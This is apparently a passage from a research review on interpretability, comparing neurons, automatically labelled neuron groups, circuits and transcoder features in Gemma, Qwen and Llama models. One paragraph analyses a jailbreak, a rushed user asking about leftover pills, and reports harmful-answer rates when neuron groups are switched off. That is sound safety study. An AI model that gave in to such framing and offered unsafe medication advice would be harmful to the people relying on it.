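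The readable circuit still depends heavily on human choices. Arora and colleagues kept 23 of the 257 neurons, partly because those 23 had meaningful descriptions, so they can't show how readable the whole circuit is. They also removed 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. This makes sense if the aim is to find what is specific to a task, but those neurons may still be necessary for the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

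The automatic descriptions often described poorly what a neuron did. For example, the researchers read the examples for one neuron in the agreement circuit and concluded that it fires on plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic description was about words for qualities or categories.

The same problem appeared with addition. The team traced circuits for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For every digit, they found a neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 if it separated them in reverse. The neuron for answers ending in 1 had an AUC of 0.999, but its description was about the word "and" before lists. When the team looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by 3 or 7, which has no special role in decimal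 addition, the AUCs stayed close to chance, so searching through many neurons doesn't by itself explain the last-digit results.

### Describing circuits automatically

The same team tried to remove the hand selection in a follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their system describes each neuron by its role in the circuit rather than by the text that activates it most. It uses two lists of numbers for each prompt. One gives the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each earlier token, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each likely next token.

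The words that activate a neuron most strongly may not reveal these roles, because the causes and effects of its activation can be far away in the text. In a random sample of neurons, the eight tokens before an activation were enough to explain it well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

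To group the neurons, ADAG compares their input lists and their output lists separately, then combines the two similarities using a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

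A language model then writes 20 candidate descriptions of each group's inputs and 20 of its outputs, and a second model uses each description to predict the numbers in the lists. Arora and colleagues compared the best automatic descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups from the Dallas circuit. For inputs, the average correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.77 for the language model's descriptions and 0.78 for the expert's. For outputs, it was 0.81 for the language model's and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because the system used the same score to pick the best of its 20 descriptions.

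ADAG found a similar Dallas circuit without hand selection. Normally, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled as promoting the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off a group for Dallas and Texas reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

The system was less reliable at explaining a jailbreak in which a rushed user asks what to do with five leftover pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. But two other groups had the opposite effect from what their labels imply. Switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful answers to zero, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The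 method can find neurons that matter for a behaviour, but its labels need to be tested by intervention.

Researchers who use features also need to group and label them, which can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do this work. It sorted transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B into groups using only the features' descriptions. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate state or country. But on addition, its labels either named single digits or were as vague as "numeric context". The team's neuron descriptions had also missed the structure of addition, so the problem seems to come more from how researchers describe units than from whether the units are neurons or features.

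### Do circuits recur from one prompt to the next?

A circuit that works for one question may not describe how the model does the task in general. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including addition, science questions and completing a sentence with the right person's name. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

A task's circuit consists of the units that rank in the top 10% by estimated contribution on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. A circuit is consistent if it includes a large share of the top units for each prompt. It is specific if removing it lowers accuracy on its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does, and the specificity gap is the difference between these two losses. The tests on Gemma-2-2B covered both neurons and SAE features from the residual stream.

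| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Share of each prompt's units in the task circuit | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | Average size of task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 91% to 100% | −0.2% | – |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Whole layers and attention heads recur from prompt to prompt, but largely because the model relies on the same ones for every task. Neurons and features are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur. Features were almost twice as consistent as neurons on average, though most of that difference came from addition, where consistency was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Judging by this one model, learned features do not solve the consistency problem.

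The feature circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits. Much of the difference arises because Li and Subramani started with far fewer features than neurons. They took 10% of all the neurons in Gemma-2-2B, about 24,000 per prompt, but 10% of only the features whose activation changed between the two paired prompts, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100. The result shows that 226 features can matter as much to a task as 2,242 neurons, but not that a neuron circuit needs to be that large. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the two kinds of circuit are equally small.

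A circuit can be correct even if its consistency is low. In the task with names, removing the features shared by most prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each prompt made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change with the prompt. The same should be true of capitals, where a question about Dallas needs units for Texas and a question about Anchorage does not. In such tasks, a list of the units shared by all prompts leaves out the ones that determine the answer.

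A more serious problem is that the circuit depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani compared circuits found with RelP to circuits found with a version of integrated gradients, measuring overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task, the overlap was only 0.16 for neurons and 0.23 for attention heads and MLP layers. With integrated gradients alone, the attention-head and MLP-layer circuits for two *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers studying the same model start with the same neurons but can still disagree about which belong to a circuit, much as SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. An attribution score is therefore a reason to test a neuron, as Arora and colleagues did with the one in layer 23, but it doesn't show on its own what the neuron does.

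## Transcoder features that copy single neurons

Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with learned features left out transcoders. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons in the MLP layers they imitate. Many of the features that fire most often were near copies of single neurons, so for these features, training a transcoder mostly recovers units the layer already had.

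### One neuron, two units

All of these models have gated MLP layers, so each neuron multiplies two numbers, one from each of its two sets of input weights. Call the numbers g, for the gate, and u. The neuron first passes g through a smooth relative of ReLU, but this hardly changes g when it is large and positive, so the activation is close to g·u, which can be rewritten as

g·u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²)/4

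If g is 3 and u is 2, then u + g is 5 and u − g is −1, so the activation is (25 − 1)/4 = 6, with almost all of it coming from the first square. If u is −2 instead, the sum is 1 and the difference is −5, so the activation is (1 − 25)/4 = −6. The neuron therefore responds strongly to two patterns in the residual stream, one along the sum of its two sets of input weights and one along their difference. It adds its output weights to the stream for the first pattern and subtracts them for the second.

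*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated neuron can add or subtract its output weights, depending on the context. It also reports that a neuron's two input weight vectors are often nearly at right angles. If the two vectors have similar lengths, their sum and difference are also nearly at right angles, so the input patterns that produce positive and negative activations have little in common.

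Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common. A neuron whose two halves each have a single meaning could look polysemantic just because a description combines them.

The sign of a neuron's activation can also separate neurons that otherwise look like duplicates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports two neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that help with addition. In the part of the residual stream that carries the sum, their output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.997. But one promotes odd sums and the other promotes even ones, because the latter's activations are always negative.

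### How common the copies are

A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose encoder direction resembles one of a single neuron's two input patterns and whose decoder direction resembles the same neuron's output weights, with the sign reversed for the negative half. Shabalin and Piotrowski required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 in some tests and 0.7 in others. The features that pass form a separate cluster in most of the transcoders, so the cut-off isn't arbitrary, although the best value varied from 0.6 to 0.9.

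A feature with a similar output direction to a neuron doesn't necessarily copy that neuron. The researchers tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired in such pairs. The median AUC was about 0.998 when the encoder similarity was at least 0.85, but the AUC was only about 0.61 when the similarity was between 0.3 and 0.5.

The table shows how common neuron features are in four Gemma 3 models, at a layer two thirds of the way up each model and with a cut-off of 0.6. McDougall and colleagues released the transcoders as part of Gemma Scope 2, and each transcoder has about 262,000 features.

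| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The second share is much larger because neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. Someone who looks at the features active on a given token will therefore see mostly neuron features, even though they are a minority of the dictionary.

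Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in neuron features' share of the dictionary to larger models having more neurons to copy, while the dictionaries stay the same width. This can only be part of the reason, because the 27B model has about three times as many neurons per layer as the 1B model, but neuron features make up a share of its dictionary that is six times as large. The 27B model has about 97,000 neuron features at this layer and only 43,000 neuron halves, which means that many halves must have more than one copy.

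In most of the transcoders, neuron features are less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they are almost absent in the first few layers. With a cut-off of 0.7, they make up an average of 22% of active features in the first half of the model and 53% in the second half. Qwen 3 1.7B is an exception, with the share falling from 26% to 14%. Neuron features may be less common in early layers because neurons there are more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

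The copies also appear in attribution graphs, which explain individual predictions. The researchers built these graphs with nine of the transcoders. In the last third of the layers, 38% to 77% of the features in the graphs were neuron features, depending on the transcoder and on how many features the researchers kept.

A neuron feature doesn't reproduce everything its neuron does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the feature typically fires about a third as often as the neuron, even if the neuron is counted as active only when it is among the 32 strongest on a token. The feature may be easier to describe than the neuron because it leaves out some of the contexts in which the neuron fires.

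SAEs copy neurons too, though less often. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the output of the same layer and looked for features whose encoder and decoder directions both resembled one neuron's output weights. With a looser similarity cut-off of 0.5, these features made up 4.4% of the dictionary and 19% of activations.

### Three tests of whether the layer uses a feature

The first test uses the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, the table has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, and its values differ from token to token because different neurons are active. A transcoder also has a Jacobian, and each active feature contributes one part of it. If the input moves slightly along the feature's encoder direction, the output moves along its decoder direction.

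Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the two tables at layer 22, treating each table as one long vector. The complete transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while its other features together scored about 0.05. The other features therefore explain almost nothing about how the layer responds to small changes.

A feature that represented a real group of neurons could also do well on the test, so this result isn't due to the test rewarding only copies of single neurons. Suppose twelve neurons are active, with equal strength and unrelated directions. A feature that copies one of them has a similarity of 1/√12, or about 0.29, to their combined Jacobian. A feature that mixes all twelve equally, on both its input and output sides, has the same similarity.

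Still, 0.3 is a low score for the complete transcoder. In late layers, an equal number of raw neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher. The test also covers only small changes, whereas researchers usually remove a feature entirely or amplify it strongly. Olah's doubt about matching a layer's Jacobian also applies here, since some of the layer's responses may be side effects of superposition.

For the second test, the researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random seed. When SAEs are trained this way, many features appear in only one of the pair. With about 32,000 features, 94% of neuron features reappeared in the other transcoder, compared with about 9% of other features. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Making the dictionary 32 times wider raised the number of recurring features only from 9,800 to 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron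 halves.

The third test measures how far training moves a feature from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder directions of neuron features ended up almost unrelated to their starting directions. The other features kept much of their original randomness. Their median cosine similarity to the starting direction was 0.48, and many were above 0.8.

In a further experiment, the researchers started the encoder directions at the neurons' input patterns, with some noise added, instead of at random. After training, 92% of features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. With 32 active features per token, starting from the neurons raised the unexplained variance only slightly, from 0.195 to 0.209. Very different encoder directions can therefore reconstruct the layer about equally well, so a feature's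 encoder direction may reflect how training began more than it reflects the layer.

The second and third tests gave much less clear results for JumpReLU transcoders. In one transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred across seeds, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. At least 80% of the recurring features were therefore not copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. In another JumpReLU run, most of the active features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

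Their conclusion that most reliably learned features are neuron features therefore holds for most of their TopK transcoders but not for the JumpReLU ones. The split between neuron features and other features on the Jacobian test appeared in JumpReLU transcoders, so no type of transcoder has yet shown a clear divide on all three tests.

In preliminary results from two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. This fits Lange and colleagues' finding that such transcoders can skip steps the model performs, but low similarity to a neuron doesn't prove that a feature is unfaithful.

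### Addition and line breaks

Studies that had already explained part of a model offer a more specific test. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. They first found a small part of the residual stream that carries the sum, by checking that copying it between prompts changed the answer accordingly. They then picked the neurons whose output weights overlapped most with that part. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

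Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum in a repeating pattern. A neuron with a period of 10 tracks the last digit, and one with a period of 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even. The other periods are 5, 20, 50 and 100. The model uses the same neurons for calculations with months. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

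Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection method to three transcoders for this layer. In one with 131,072 features, it selected 87. Of these, 63 each had a decoder direction that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. They then subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output.

| Units removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
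| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 close matches | 75.2% |

Removing all 87 features does almost as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder has captured most of this mechanism. But removing the close copies alone accounts for only 19 of the 64 points lost. Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regarded them as artefacts of incomplete training. That explanation doesn't fit well with the combined result, because removing these features along with the copies loses another 45 points. The 24 features seem to carry enough of the sum to compensate partly when the copies are missing.

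Their second case concerns line breaks. Anthropic researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular character positions within a line and help the model predict where the line will end. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, using passages from *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to fixed widths. Of the eight features in layer 20 with the clearest peaks, seven followed the response of a single neuron. These eight may not be typical, because a looser search across all layers found 142 features with a peak, and only 27 of them were neuron features.

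### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output much better than a small number of neurons can. Keeping only the most active neuron halves in Gemma 3 4B gave a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. It also greatly changed the model's predictions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reduced this damage by training a linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons beat the transcoders on the replacement test across several models. The neurons still had substantially higher reconstruction error. The researchers conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

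The neurons had two advantages in this comparison. Each correction in Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million trained weights and changes what every neuron writes, so the replacement no longer uses the model's own output weights. The researchers also trained the corrections partly on the model's final predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to match the layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on final predictions, the transcoders caught up with weight decomposition. Transcoders trained this way might also catch up with corrected neurons.

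Transcoder features also stay interpretable at lower activations, where neurons become harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asking it which set a further passage belonged to. Neurons did as well as transcoder features on this test only when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations.

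Neurons were better than transcoder features at recognising labelled concepts. The researchers compared the two on the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, where simpler classifiers had outperformed SAEs. They used a single neuron half or a single transcoder feature for each task. The neurons' average AUC was higher in all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.07.

The transcoders outperformed neurons on tasks that required recognising a particular two-word phrase. To study this, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". They tested whether units in the first six layers could tell each phrase from text that contained only one of its words in the relevant place. Neurons still had a high average AUC of 0.988. For each phrase, the researchers also checked whether the passage that most strongly activated the best unit contained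 the phrase.

| Model | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.7% | 0.6% |

A neuron can help recognise "social security" among matched examples but respond more strongly to something else in ordinary text. The high AUC therefore doesn't show that any single neuron represents the phrase on its own, though many transcoder features apparently do.

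How well transcoders do this depends on their training. The Qwen result comes from a transcoder trained with nested dictionaries, like a Matryoshka SAE. An ordinary TopK transcoder had a similar AUC, but the passages that activated its features most strongly contained the phrase only 2.6% of the time. It is also uncertain whether the model treats each phrase as a unit, because a transcoder can lower its penalty by giving a common phrase its own feature even if the layer handles the phrase through several neurons.

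### A feature for "red"

A transcoder can combine ambiguous neurons into a clearer feature. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active at that word, but none responded only to "red".

| Neuron | What activates it strongly |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "Red", "transparent" and words about visibility |
| 7405 | Names of colours and the word "color" |
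| 10102 | Similar-looking pieces of words, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

A TopK transcoder had two features that responded to "red" and only weakly resembled neuron 5039. One had a decoder direction of approximately

0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + smaller amounts of two other neurons

where each neuron stands for the direction of its output weights. This mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the feature's decoder direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The combination makes sense because "transparent" activates the first neuron but isn't a colour, and "blue" is a colour but doesn't activate the first neuron. Only "red" fits both.

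On the same prompt, the Gemma Scope transcoder instead had features that copied the three neurons, including one that responded to both "red" and "transparent". Whether a transcoder separates the meanings of an ambiguous neuron can therefore depend on how researchers trained it. This comparison uses a single prompt, chosen because several related neurons were active.

A broader measurement suggests that other features are also connected to small groups of neurons. When a typical Gemma Scope feature in this layer fired, the neuron with the most similar weights was among the 128 most active neurons about 63% of the time, compared with about 1% expected by chance. At least one of the next three most similar neurons was among those 128 75% of the time. Most features in this dictionary are not neuron features, so this result would be hard to explain if their directions were arbitrary. The measurement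 shows that the neurons and features are active together, but not that the layer uses the combination as a unit.

### Why an earlier comparison found few copies

Ye and colleagues had found a close neuron for only 3.2% of the features in a Gemma-2-2B transcoder. This figure is much lower than the shares of activations that Shabalin and Piotrowski reported, partly because the methods differed in several ways.

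The largest difference may be that Ye and colleagues counted every feature once, however often it fired. Neuron features make up only 8.9% of the Gemma 3 4B dictionary by that count, even though they account for 63.8% of activations.

Ye and colleagues also required a cosine similarity above 0.9. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the share of neurons with a matching decoder direction from 78% to 56%. The stricter cut-off can explain only part of the gap.

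The other two differences are the layer and the sign. Ye and colleagues studied layer 13 of 26, while neuron features are usually more common in higher layers. They also matched each feature to the neuron with the highest cosine similarity, without taking the absolute value. A perfect copy of a neuron's negative half has a similarity of −1 to that neuron's output weights, so their method would pair the feature with some other neuron.

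Shabalin and Piotrowski did not retest the same transcoder, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes. They tested a cross-layer transcoder of similar width for Gemma-2-2B, at a later layer and with a cut-off of 0.6. There, neuron features made up 28.7% of the dictionary and 49.3% of activations.

### Mixture-of-experts models

All 13 transcoders in the main comparison are for dense models, in which every token passes through the whole MLP layer. The models have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers mostly studied base models, which have not been further trained as chatbots, on English text. They scored interpretability automatically, without a systematic human evaluation, and focused on strong activations. A neuron's weaker activations might carry information that neither the pruned neurons nor the scores capture.

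Many recent open models use a mixture of experts instead. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in these models are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models. It attributes this to the router sending each expert only a limited, related set of tokens, which gives the expert's neurons fewer different things to respond to.

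Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary support for this in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 128 routed experts per layer. When they repeated the phrase test on neurons in these experts, the best neuron's strongest passage contained the phrase 20.1% of the time. This is far above the rate for neurons in the dense models and close to the Qwen transcoder's rate.

Such models have so many neurons that a transcoder may add little. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 halves, nearly as many as the features in a typical large transcoder. Ideally, a transcoder of that size would simply reproduce the layer, with one feature for each half. The transcoder that the researchers trained copied only 25.6% of the neurons. Starting its encoder directions at the neurons' input patterns raised this to 44%. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features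 as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models.

Copying every neuron is difficult even when the copy has the same architecture as the original. The researchers trained a new gated MLP to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. It had as many neurons as the original but recovered only 72.6% of them at a cut-off of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar with the Sparse Transformer. Their transcoder had low reconstruction error but only partly matched the model's neurons. The lack of a matching feature is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant.
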